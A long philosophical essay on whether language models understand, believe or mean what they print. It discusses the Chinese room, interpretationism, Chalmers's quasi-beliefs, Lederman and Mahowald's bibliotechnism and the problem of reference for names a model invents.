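Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, a newsletter essay, declares the Chinese room argument dead because language models do have a semantics. In training, they learn to place words in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar meanings tend to lie close together. The essay illustrates this with a simple graph that has "degree of lethality" on one axis and "speed" on the other. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The distances then work out as follows:

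- rattlesnake to scorpion: √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2
- rattlesnake to tiger: √(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.3

The coordinates for "rattlesnake" are closer to those for "scorpion" than to those for "tiger", as we might expect, since rattlesnakes and scorpions are both slow and venomous. According to the essay, a word's coordinates do a similar job to the information in a person's brain about the word's meaning. The man in the Chinese room has nothing similar, only rules for getting from one string of symbols to another.

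Searle could answer with a line from 1980: "All the computer has is more symbols." Suppose the man's rulebook included coordinates for every Chinese word and a formula for distances. He could work out that one word is closer to a second than to a third, but not that any of them is about snakes. The essay's author labeled the graph's axes in English, and without those labels the same three points could just as well represent three coats by price and warmth. A space with thousands of dimensions would fit far fewer subjects, so there may be less ambiguity. But even a perfect fit wouldn't explain why the space is *about* animals and doesn't merely resemble them in structure.

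Nonzero anticipates a reply along these lines and points to models that also process images. Someone can aim a phone's camera at an apple, ask what it is and get the right answer, so the model connects the word with the fruit as well as with other words. This is the robot reply again, applied to a more capable system. People who were convinced by Searle's answer to the robot reply will give the same answer here, while those who sided with Fodor can now cite an actual machine.

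Training is a more important difference between a language model and the room. The man in the room was taught nothing and follows rules that programmers wrote. A language model's internal states developed because they helped it predict text, which is more like the history of the rat that learned to press a lever when a light was on. Dretske was sceptical about intentionality in most machines, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his theory would allow it in artificial systems with the right history of learning.

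Searle has an answer to this as well, since training is itself a program. The man could start with random numbers, adjust them by a rule after every wrong prediction, and end up with a working model while still not understanding Chinese. But this again shows only that the man wouldn't understand, so the systems reply still applies. Whether a model's internal states represent anything depends on evidence about those states, which the thought experiment can't provide.

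### Can billions of conversations outweigh a thought experiment?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that philosophers should stop worrying about the Chinese room. They argue that hundreds of millions of people, over billions of exchanges, have come to think that ChatGPT understands and answers their questions, even though they know it isn't a biological system. They contrast this with some theorists' reactions to a "weird vignette" about a man looking up symbols. If reactions to a story count as evidence, they say, then judgements from long experience with an actual system must count for far more. They start from observations such as "ChatGPT told me that Paris is the capital of France" and leave it to theories of meaning to explain how this is possible.

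Searle's critics are right that the vignette is weak. It asks us to trust our reaction to a process unlike any we have seen, and the case of the water pipes relies almost entirely on that reaction. The critics also have evidence against one of Searle's predictions. He granted that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to ascribe intentionality to it, but he expected us to stop as soon as we learned that it ran on a formal program. Users of ChatGPT know that it is a computer program, and many still say that it understands.

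It is less clear what the billions of exchanges are evidence *for*. In Searle's story, too, the people outside take the answers for those of a Chinese speaker. He built their reaction into the case, so more reactions of the same kind can't count against him. Suppose that users would say "it understands" with probability *p* if a fluent chatbot had intrinsic intentionality, and with the same probability if it had only the fluency. By Bayes' theorem, *n* independent reports change the odds between these two hypotheses as follows:

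odds after = odds before × (p/p)ⁿ = odds before

A billion reports change the odds no more than one does. Cappelen and Dever could object that a system without understanding would eventually make a mistake that revealed this, so the two probabilities would be unequal. That is a fair objection to the idea that chatbots work by some crude trick, but it doesn't work against Searle, because he never expected the man in the room to make such a mistake.

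If millions of people read a chatbot's sentences as English and rely on them, that bears directly on whether the sentences have derived meaning. But the number of users can't show that the chatbot has intrinsic intentionality, because intrinsic intentionality wouldn't depend on having users.

Cappelen and Dever's observations are more relevant to whether ChatGPT literally understands a question. But people may keep using a figure of speech for centuries without believing it, as they do when they say that the sun rises. We need to know that users mean it literally when they say ChatGPT understands before we can count what they say as evidence that it does.

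## Is it only a manner of speaking to say that a chatbot believes or wants something?

Suppose someone wants to buy a lamp this evening and asks a chatbot where to go. It recommends a shop across town, although there is a lamp shop on the corner. "It thinks the corner shop is closed," the user tells a friend. On the as-if reading, the chatbot doesn't think anything, and the remark is like saying that the lawn is thirsty. The remark is still useful, because it explains the recommendation and lets the friend predict how the chatbot will respond if anyone mentions the corner shop.

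This reading combines the claim that speakers don't mean "thinks" literally with the claim that the chatbot has no thoughts. Either could be true without the other. Speakers might mean the word literally and be wrong, or they might use it figuratively for a system that does think.

### Metaphor, loose talk and pretence

If "thinks" is a metaphor, the user's sentence is simply false when taken literally, like the one about the lawn.

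Loose talk is different because it is close to the truth. Cappelen and Dever's example is "Dinner will be served in an hour", which nobody takes to mean exactly 3,600 seconds. If saying that a chatbot thinks is loose talk, then the chatbot does something close enough to thinking for the purposes of the conversation.

Another possibility is that users are pretending. Mallory (2023) develops this view in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, building on the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of make-believe with props. When children hold a tea party with a flat rock for a table and leaves for cups, pouring water onto a leaf fills a cup in the game. If the wind carries off a leaf, a guest loses a cup, though none of the children chose this. A chatbot's text could be the same kind of prop. When "The shop is closed" appears on the screen, it becomes true in the game that the chatbot has said so, and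 this can surprise the user, who didn't choose the words.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that using words such as "knows" and "believes" can lead us to see these systems as more human-like than they are. In 2023 he and his colleagues proposed that a chatbot plays a character. On their account, the chatbot, not the user, is performing, and the belief about the shop belongs to the character, as jealousy belongs to Othello.

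Users' answers when questioned are relevant to the first three proposals, which are about what speakers mean, but have little bearing on the role-play proposal, which is about the chatbot.

### Do speakers take it back?

Cappelen and Dever argue that users are neither speaking loosely nor pretending. Their main test is how the speaker responds to a challenge. If a man says his refrigerator is angry with him, and a friend asks whether refrigerators can really get angry, he will take it back and explain that the ice machine keeps turning off. If he says ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London, and the friend asks whether ChatGPT really tells people things, he will say yes and describe the directions.

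These dialogues are invented, though plausible, and they use verbs such as "tell", "find" and "answer". A driver will also insist that her satnav told her to turn left, but she needn't think it believes anything about the road. "Thinks" and "wants" would be a harder test. If the friend asks, "Does it really *think* the shop is closed?", the lamp buyer might well reply only, "That's what it said."

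Refusing to take something back doesn't rule out a dead metaphor either, since people will also insist that a laptop really has a memory.

Some of Cappelen and Dever's other arguments work only against the claim that users are speaking loosely. We can say that dinner will be ready in *roughly* an hour, but "Claude roughly answered my question", said of Anthropic's chatbot, can only mean that its answer was a little off the point. Similarly, 58 minutes is close to an hour on a scale of time, but no such scale measures how close something comes to answering a question. These are good reasons to deny that users are speaking loosely. But they don't rule out metaphor, because "The lawn is roughly thirsty" sounds just as odd, and no scale measures how close dry grass comes to thirst.

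Their argument from conjunctions does bear on metaphor. We can say "Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question", using one verb for both. Simon answered literally, so it would be strange if the same word were figurative for ChatGPT. Speakers do sometimes stretch a word this way, as when a gardener says "The lawn and I are both thirsty", but people hear that as a joke, and the sentence about Simon and ChatGPT isn't one. I think this is their best linguistic evidence, at least for "answered".

 

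They argue that talk of a chatbot's beliefs and wants isn't pretence, because make-believe takes effort, so players eventually stop, and because players can change the game as they go. When a stick that serves as a sword breaks, children can decide that the sword has broken or carry on as though it were whole. Users of Claude never decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count as a question about their favourite Hitchcock film. But not all make-believe can be changed in this way. Someone reading *Emma* can't decide that its heroine is poor, and is still engaging with a fiction.

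Pretence may also fit some users better than others. Cappelen and Dever observe that people who get tips about Madrid from Claude don't imagine that it may have been there. But Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, describe users who imagine that an artificial agent has a life of its own and does things when they aren't looking. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, pretence would explain why people become attached to chatbots yet switch them off without guilt. The lack of guilt is weak evidence of pretence, because someone could sincerely think that a chatbot has beliefs but no feelings, and see nothing wrong with switching it off.

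Cappelen and Dever object to Shanahan and his colleagues on other grounds. They argue that an actor needs beliefs about the part and an intention to play it, so a chatbot that plays a role would have *more* of a mind than one that simply believes what it prints. The objection works against anyone who means "role play" literally, but a puppet can play Hamlet without planning anything. If "role play" is figurative, the literal claim is that the model continues a text as a certain character would, and we still have to ask whether such a system has beliefs.

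### What have researchers asked users?

Researchers have often asked people which mental states chatbots have, but far less often what people mean by their answers. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) distinguishes several attitudes that the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious" might express, from pretence through various forms of belief to delusion. He says that nobody has systematically investigated which of these attitudes users have.

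A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey of 300 US residents, in which 67 per cent attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT after an interaction. If the 300 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so the majority is unlikely to be due to chance. But "some level" can cover both people who are convinced that ChatGPT has experiences and people who merely hesitate to say that it has none. The survey was also about consciousness, and a person could think that ChatGPT has beliefs while doubting that it feels anything.

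*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 470 participants. The researchers recorded how far participants attributed each of 40 mental capacities to language models, and found that a video presenting the models as companions affected the answers. The models were the same whatever participants had watched, so the answers depend partly on how someone has just described the models, and we shouldn't treat them as simple reports of what users have observed in conversation. The researchers also warn that people find it hard to report accurately what they believe about the nature of AI systems.

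Research on robots has come closer to addressing literal meaning. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, asks whether people who attribute mental states to a robot are committed to the robot's really having them. He discusses researchers who tentatively suggest that this commitment makes no difference to how well people predict the robot's behaviour, because they know of no evidence that it does. Their suggestion rests on that lack of evidence, not on a test. If they are right, we can't tell whether users mean what they say literally by watching how successfully they deal with a chatbot, since someone who speaks figuratively would do just as well.

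A more direct study could put the same challenge to participants about a friend, a chatbot, a satnav and a refrigerator, asking whether each "really" told them something and then whether it "really" believes it. If people stood by "believes" for the chatbot as firmly as for the friend, but took it back for the satnav, that would be evidence for what Cappelen and Dever's invented dialogues only suggest.

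### What usage can't show

Even that result would be about speakers. Many people once sincerely said that whales were fish. How they used the word "fish" is evidence of what they meant by it. They were right if they meant any animal that lives in the sea, but wrong if they meant a cold-blooded animal with gills, however many of them agreed.

Cappelen and Dever reply that they rely on users' experience as well as on how people talk. Users experience a conversation, with questions, answers and clarifications, and would still experience one even if they described it loosely. Cappelen and Dever add that the impression of dealing with a speaker soon wears off with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but lasts through long use of a language model.

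In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) raise two problems for this contrast. Language models can become less accurate in long conversations, so the impression isn't always as stable as Cappelen and Dever suggest. And where a model does stay consistent, that might only strengthen the illusion, which Freire and colleagues compare to seeing faces in clouds. They also describe a classic experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles. The viewers described pursuit, conflict and fear, although the shapes had no feelings.

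We see faces on people as well as in clouds, so the comparison with clouds doesn't prove that the impression of a chatbot's mind is false. To say whether the impression is correct, we need an account of what it takes to have a belief. On Daniel Dennett's account, the user's success in predicting the chatbot matters much more than Searle would allow.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we use what it is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because someone set it for seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For the chatbot and the lamp, this works as follows:

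1. We assume that the chatbot will act rationally.
2. We work out what it ought to believe, given the information it has. It has opened a web page that gives the corner shop's closing time as five o'clock, and its clock says six. So it should believe that the shop is closed.
3. We work out what it ought to want, given its purpose and situation. Its developers trained it to be helpful and the user wants a lamp tonight, so it should want to find one tonight.
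4. We predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. So it will recommend a shop that is still open.

We can do this without knowing any of the model's weights. We can also predict what the chatbot would have done in other circumstances. If the web page had given the closing time as eight, the chatbot would have recommended the corner shop.

So far this is only a method, and a person could use it on a chatbot, or even a lawn, without thinking that either has beliefs. Interpretationism turns the method into a theory of belief. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) roughly defines it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. People pass this test, but an apple fails it because gravity already explains its fall.

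The definition allows for other explanations of the same behaviour. A complete account of a woman's brain might explain why she went to the fridge, but "She wanted milk and thought there was some" would still be a good explanation. So for an interpretationist, the fact that a language model only performs arithmetic doesn't rule out its having beliefs or desires. The theory also doesn't require the system to be conscious. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* applies the theory to models that invent names for new things, and takes this behaviour as evidence that they have attitudes.

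*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with other parts, such as a written record of past events. One agent in a 2023 simulation started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in its record, and the agents consider their goals when deciding what to attend to. An interpreter has more evidence here than in a single exchange with a chatbot, because they can check whether the agent's later behaviour fits the goal and the record.

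### Real believer or as-if believer?

Searle could accept every prediction about the lamp. He would say that the predictions succeed because the chatbot behaves like someone with beliefs, and that this resemblance also makes the figure of speech apt. Dennett thought there was nothing further to find out. He held that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*).

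So interpretationists think the ascription is literally true. It seems that it would stay true even if nobody used the chatbot or took any attitude to it, because the theory requires only that beliefs *can* explain the behaviour well, not that anyone has explained it that way. By the test used earlier for sorting ascriptions, the chatbot's belief would then be intrinsic. This is an awkward result for Dennett, who wanted philosophers to give up the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality.

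One argument for interpretationism is that we ascribe beliefs to other people from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads. But this shows only that behaviour is good evidence of belief, which Searle needn't deny. Interpretationists make the stronger claim that the right pattern of behaviour is all there is to having beliefs.

Millière and Buckner recall a challenge to this stronger claim. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that held intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of every possible exchange and printing the matching reply. We could predict what it would say by ascribing beliefs to it, as we do with a person. If it still has no beliefs, then being predictable in this way isn't enough for having them, and how a system produces its behaviour also matters. I find this persuasive as an objection to interpretationism, but much less so as an argument about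 chatbots, because language models produce text that doesn't occur in their training data, so they aren't looking up stored replies.

Interpretationism doesn't guarantee that chatbots have beliefs either, because it requires their behaviour to show a stable enough pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein examine language models' internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. According to Millière and Buckner, they find good evidence of representations but doubt that these amount to full beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt. If a chatbot says that the corner shop is closed when asked "Is it open?" and that it is open when asked "Is it closed?", we can predict very little by assuming that it has a belief about the shop.

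### Quasi-beliefs

David Chalmers wants to keep what is useful in interpretationism without its controversial theory of belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the systems we talk to have *quasi*-beliefs and *quasi*-desires. The positions compare as follows:

- Interpretationism: a system believes that *p* if and only if we can interpret its behaviour, in an appropriate way, as that of something that believes that *p*.
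- Chalmers: a system quasi-believes that *p* if and only if we can interpret its behaviour in that same way.
- Searle: we may be able to interpret a system's behaviour in that way even though it has no beliefs at all.

The second statement defines a new word, so an interpretationist and a follower of Searle can both accept it. They can agree that the chatbot quasi-believes that the shop is closed and still disagree about whether it actually believes this.

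A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. People therefore have quasi-beliefs too, and the term does not mean a weak or partial belief. A system can have quasi-beliefs without having any mental states. Chalmers says they are easy to have, and gives the example of a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment. We can interpret the Roomba as believing that the apartment has a certain layout and wanting to cover it. So the claim that a chatbot has quasi-beliefs is literally true of its behaviour, but leaves open whether its beliefs are real or as-if.

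Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this makes the term apply too easily to be of much use, since even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He adds that a chatbot's quasi-beliefs reverse immediately when a user tells it to play a villain, which he thinks is more like a prediction tied to a context than a psychological state.

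His first complaint is fair if we expect quasi-beliefs to distinguish ELIZA from a modern chatbot, but Chalmers introduced them so that people could discuss a system's behaviour without settling that question. The second complaint depends on what has the quasi-beliefs. Chalmers thinks that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, not to the model as a whole. Two conversations with opposite quasi-beliefs could then involve two entities, neither of them inconsistent. That doesn't explain a reversal within one conversation, where Chalmers can reply only that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation. We have to test a given chatbot to find out whether it has such a core.

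Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also suggests that researchers look beyond an AI system's behaviour for "generalized propositional attitudes". These would include states that resemble beliefs and desires in some respects but don't fit the everyday categories. As with quasi-beliefs, researchers could use the concept without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

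### If the metaphor dies

Searle expected some computer metaphors to become literal. If in twenty years every dictionary lists chatbots among the things that believe, "believes" could ascribe the same property to a chatbot as to a person, or a different one, depending on how the word came to be applied to chatbots.

The word "believe" might acquire a second sense, as "memory" did. "My brother and my laptop both have excellent memories" is a pun because it uses "memories" in two senses at once. If "My sister and the chatbot both believe the shop is closed" came to sound like a pun too, "believe" would ascribe one property to the sister and another to the chatbot.

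Or "believes" might keep a single sense that becomes wider. "Sail" used to imply that a ship had sails, but now we can say without punning that a yacht and a diesel ferry both sail at noon. We ascribe the same thing to both vessels, but we learn less about the yacht from the word than we used to. If "believes" widened in this way, we would use it to ascribe the same property to the sister and the chatbot. But that property would involve less than the one we now ascribe to her, and we would need another word to ask whether the chatbot has the rest.

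The meaning of "believes" might also not change at all. Biologists didn't have to change what "alive" meant to conclude that bacteria were alive. Interpretationists think "believes" is similar, and that chatbots may already satisfy it. People in twenty years would be saying of chatbots exactly what we now say of each other only if the meaning stayed the same. We couldn't show that it had just by noting that "believes" applies to both people and chatbots without a pun, because that would also be true if the meaning had widened.

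Rathkopf (2026), in *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?*, argues that some psychological descriptions of language models can be literally true and still mislead. Everyday psychological words carry assumptions from the human case, such as that the believer is stable and accountable. If the user's sister believes that the corner shop is closed, she will probably still believe it when someone else asks her an hour later, and we can blame her if she didn't bother to check. Neither is necessarily true of a chatbot. Rathkopf therefore calls for shared ways of saying which of these assumptions apply to language models.

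He uses claims about AI deception as a test case. Suppose the corner shop was open after all, and the lamp buyer says the chatbot lied. A liar is usually understood to be someone who says something she believes to be false. If "believes" has a thinner sense for chatbots, then so does "lied", but the buyer's friend will probably take "lied" in its usual sense.

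## Can new text written by a machine take its meaning from human text?

People can read and act on what a chatbot prints even if the chatbot believes nothing. If its sentences mean something, the meaning may come from the people who wrote its training text. The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests something like this when she compares language models to libraries and printing presses. She calls them all cultural technologies because they pass on information that people already had.

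The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald develop the comparison in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. They call their version bibliotechnism and define it as the view that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

A photocopier passes on the meaning of a page by copying it, but a language model often produces sentences that nobody has written before, so it has no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain how most of these sentences get their meaning but has serious trouble with names that a model invents.

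### Basic and derivative meaning

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", she produces an inscription, one written occurrence of those words. Lederman and Mahowald say her inscription has *basic* meaning, because an agent produced it directly, while the printed copies of her book have *derivative* meaning. They stipulate that only agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions, can produce inscriptions with basic meaning. So if bibliotechnism is true, a language model's text has derivative meaning or none.

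Searle draws his line between intrinsic and derived intentionality in a different place. On his scheme, the biographer's inscription has derived intentionality, as the copies do, because it is just ink. Only her thought about Shakespeare has intrinsic intentionality. So if a chatbot's text turned out to have basic meaning, its intentionality would still be derived, but from the chatbot's own attitudes rather than ours.

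### From a photocopier to a language model

Suppose a page of the biography blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. Nobody meant to make the copy, but the name on it still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that an inscription can inherit its meaning through the right kind of causal chain, without anyone supervising the process.

To see what happens when a machine doesn't copy whole sentences, take an invented training text of four sentences:

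- Mozart wrote operas.
- Mozart wrote letters.
- Mozart wrote symphonies.
- Austen wrote novels.

It has twelve words. "Wrote" occurs four times, "Mozart" three times and each of the other five words once.

A unigram model draws one of the twelve words at random, copies it, and draws again from all twelve. The probability that its first three words are "Mozart wrote novels" is:

3/12 × 4/12 × 1/12 = 1/144

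The model is more likely to print "wrote wrote wrote", which has a probability of 1/27. Each word it prints is a copy of a word somebody wrote, so "Mozart" refers to Mozart, much as it would on a photocopy. But Lederman and Mahowald hold that the string "Mozart wrote novels" means nothing when this model prints it, because the words came together by accident. They compare such strings to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

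They say the same of a string that happens to match an original. The model prints "Mozart wrote operas" with a probability of 1/144 too, but in only one in twelve of those cases has it drawn the three words of the first sentence in order. Even then the match is a coincidence. If someone shuffled the words across all four sentences, the model would print the same strings with the same probabilities, so how people combined the words has no effect on what it prints.

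A name-swapping model replaces each name in a sentence it is given with one drawn at random from all the names in its training text. Three of the four names in our text are "Mozart", so if we give it "Austen wrote novels", it prints "Mozart wrote novels" three times out of four. Nobody wrote that sentence, and it is false, but Lederman and Mahowald would count it as meaningful. Their own example is "Plato was born in 1564", which such a model could make from the sentence about Shakespeare. The new name gets its reference from earlier uses of that name, and the sentence keeps the structure that a person gave it.

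The same three words can therefore be false when one machine prints them and meaningless when another does, and a reader couldn't tell which from the words alone. This is plausible if meaning depends on causal history. Similarly, a real banknote differs from a perfect forgery only in where it came from.

### A test for inherited structure

Lederman and Mahowald say that the name-swapping model is *causally sensitive* to the structure of its source. They offer a rough test of whether a model is causally sensitive to some property P:

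1. If the source text had P, would the model reliably produce text with P?
2. If the source text lacked P, would the model reliably produce text without P?

Let P be the property of forming a sentence. The name-swapping model passes the test because it turns "Austen wrote novels" into another sentence and "novels wrote Austen wrote" into another jumble. The unigram model fails the first part of the test because it prints mostly jumbles even when its source consists of sentences.

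For a language model, P can't be grammaticality, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald propose *intelligibility* instead. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand an inscription of it according to the conventions of English. An intelligible string can be false, like "Shakespeare was born in 2023", and a particular inscription of it may mean nothing, for example if the wind formed it.

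They argue that modern language models pass the test, because these models produce mostly intelligible text and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Each word then inherits its meaning from earlier inscriptions of that word, and the sentence inherits what they call the "glue" that holds the words together.

They admit that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal sensitivity. Bigram models, which choose each word based only on the word before it, show why passing isn't sufficient. Trained on our four sentences, a bigram model starts with "Mozart" three times out of four, always continues with "wrote", and then picks one of the four nouns with equal probability. So it prints "Mozart wrote novels" with probability 3/4 × 1 × 1/4 = 3/16.

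Lederman and Mahowald think that a sentence from a bigram model is probably not meaningful as a whole, because its first word can affect its last only through the word between them. In our example, the first word makes no difference to the last. Yet the model passes the test, because it prints an intelligible sentence every time and wouldn't if we shuffled its source. They could correctly reply that with a realistic source it would soon drift into nonsense. But then their verdict on the short sentences rests on a judgement about the right kind of causal connection, and the test doesn't supply that judgement.

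Modern language models are less of a borderline case. Attention lets an early word directly affect a much later one, and their text stays intelligible for pages.

### Is training just counting?

Samuel Wheeler objects to the idea that models inherit reference from their training text. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, he argues that what people post online gives a model only data about sequences of words. He compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books, where the count doesn't depend on whether Kant and Ayer meant anything by their sentences.

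Wheeler is arguing against Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, which starts from Saul Kripke's account of names. On that account, someone first gives a thing its name, and other people then pick up the name from one another, each intending to use it for the same thing as before. A person can therefore refer to Einstein even if his only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb. Koch grants that a language model has no intentions, but argues that its design takes their place, because its makers built it to keep using words as they are used in its training text.

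Wheeler's comparison works for the unigram model but not for a language model. If we shuffled every word in his library, the number of "and"s would stay the same, but a language model trained on the result would produce nonsense. The order of the words in the books depends on what Kant and Ayer wanted to say, so a machine that learns this order is indirectly affected by what they meant. Similarly, a photocopier makes meaningful copies even though it responds to dark patches on a page and not to meanings.

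Wheeler himself agrees that the training text matters. He imagines a duplicate of a language model coming into existence by accident, and thinks its sentences would be neither true nor false, because nobody trained it on anything people had written.

Other philosophers deny, for different reasons, that machine text inherits meaning from human text. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) denies that a word's history generally grounds what it refers to. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that literal meaning requires intentions that models lack. If either objection succeeds, causal sensitivity to human text isn't enough to give machine text its meaning.

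### Causal history or users?

On Lederman and Mahowald's account, an inscription has derivative meaning because of where it came from. Searle holds that its derivative meaning depends on how people use or regard it. The two accounts usually lead to the same conclusion, since library books, for example, have both authors and readers.

Suppose, however, that the wind blows the sand on a beach into shapes that look like the words "Path closed". A warden finds them just after a landslip blocks the cliff path. She ropes them off to protect them, and walkers read them and turn back. No causal chain connects the shapes with anyone's earlier use of those words, so on the causal account they mean nothing. But the warden and the walkers use them as a sign, so on Searle's account they mean that the path is closed, and they will be false once someone clears it.

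Lederman and Mahowald could reply that the warden adopts the shapes as her own inscription, and so gives them basic meaning. This is reasonable, but they would then be conceding that people can give meaning to shapes that had none when they formed. Users often do this with a chatbot's text. Someone who pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into a letter and signs it uses it to tell the recipient something. That paragraph would be meaningful in the letter even if Wheeler were right about training.

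On the causal account, a paragraph that a language model prints and nobody ever reads has a meaning. Whether it has one on Searle's account is less clear, because that depends on which use counts. If English speakers' general use of the words is enough, the unread paragraph is meaningful, but so are the shapes in the sand before the warden arrives. If someone has to use this particular paragraph, it means nothing until someone does. Searle's example of "j'ai grand soif" suggests the first reading, because it is about what French people can use the words to express, and he doesn't mention who wrote them down.

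A text can get its meaning from people through its causal history, its use, or both, and in each case its intentionality is derived.

### Names that nobody has used before

When a machine puts existing words in a new order, each word can take its meaning from human text, but a name the machine invents has no earlier use to take its meaning from. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem and illustrate it with two tasks.

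In the first, Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts without revealing who they were. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century and wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy. Starlight grew "increasingly paranoid", was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody in the training text used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, the name can't have inherited that reference from that text.

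In the second task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and then describes the picture using those names. It might draw a house with a crooked chimney, call the chimney "Brindle" and write that Brindle leans to the left. The chimney didn't exist until the model drew it, so nobody could have referred to it before. Lederman and Mahowald don't report a trial of this task. Based on other studies of what models could do with pictures made from code, they infer that it was well within the models' abilities.

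The second task is the better example because it is clear what "Brindle" is supposed to refer to, whereas most of the description of Marion Starlight also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just. He sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. One could test this by stopping the exchange after the description and asking the model who Starlight was, many times from the same point. If it answered "Robespierre" on some runs and "Saint-Just" on others, it would be doubtful that the name had referred to either.

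In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch defends his account of inherited reference but doesn't extend it to cases like these. He argues in part that a model can't intend a name to refer to something new, so its uses follow those in the training text. That helps with "Einstein", but "Brindle" has no earlier use to follow. Worse, if the training text mentions a dog called Brindle, the account might imply that the model's sentence is about that dog.

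*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly describes any referential organisation in a language model as derivative, and suggests that profiles inherited from human language may guide the model's output. People's regular use of "Paris" gives it such a profile, which a newly coined name lacks.

### Whose intention could fix the reference?

Bibliotechnists can still look for a human intention elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places to look.

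Some philosophers think models acquire reference from human feedback in posttraining. But base models, which receive no such feedback, also produce text that seems meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that base models could do the naming tasks well enough to have as strong a claim to meaning as posttrained models.

The people who built the model might also have had a general intention that covers new names. A precise thermometer can display a temperature nobody has thought about, and the display refers to that temperature because its makers intended the digits to work that way. Machines can introduce names in a similar way. When a patient arrives at a clinic, a ticket machine prints "A57", and "A57" refers to her for the rest of the morning. Nobody at the clinic chose the label for her, and nobody supposes the machine intended anything.

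Wheeler defends this approach more fully. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although no employee had either man in mind. Wheeler attributes this to intentions that the bank and its customers share. He argues that ChatGPT's sentences can likewise be true or false because its designers meant it to give true answers to questions, and succeeded.

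Lederman and Mahowald object to the view that designers' intentions fix what a model's new names refer to. Two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. If the view were right, the same new name would refer to something if the first team's model produced it but not if the second's did. Lederman and Mahowald find this odd, but they accept a similar result for identical marks in the sand, which mean something only if a person rather than the wind made them. If origin can make the difference for the marks, it is hard to see why it couldn't for two identical models.

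A better objection is that a general intention needs something to fill in the details. The clinic's rule is that a ticket stands for whoever took it. The corresponding rule for a chatbot would be that a new name stands for whatever the chatbot introduced it for, but something still has to settle what that is. The text itself may settle it for "Brindle". If the model has printed "Let's call the crooked chimney Brindle", and those words have inherited their ordinary English meanings, the sentence ties the name to the chimney. The text leaves more open for "Marion Starlight", because the model was told to conceal the connection.

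The third possible source of the made-up name's reference is the prompt, since the user may intend the name to refer to whoever best fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald reply with a case in which no user has that intention. Someone feeds a language model random strings of words from a unigram model, and one string happens to match the request about a historical person. Lederman and Mahowald think that if the model gave the same answer, "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.

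This intuition is a weak foundation. The random string means nothing by their own account of unigram models, so the language model hasn't received a request. Anyone who thinks that users give the name its reference can say that the name refers to nobody without a user, and only seems to refer to someone because we know what the same text would mean in a real exchange.

Finally, the reference might come from readers. Cappelen and Dever suggested in 2021 that what a system's words mean depends on what an interpreter could come to know from them. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option for a bibliotechnist. It correctly implies that writing by the wind has no meaning, since it is too random to give anyone knowledge. But a frog could evolve to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds to English speakers like "rain". People could learn about the weather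 from it, so the theory seems to imply that the croak is a meaningful word. That isn't plausible, because the croak is a natural sign, like a tree ring.

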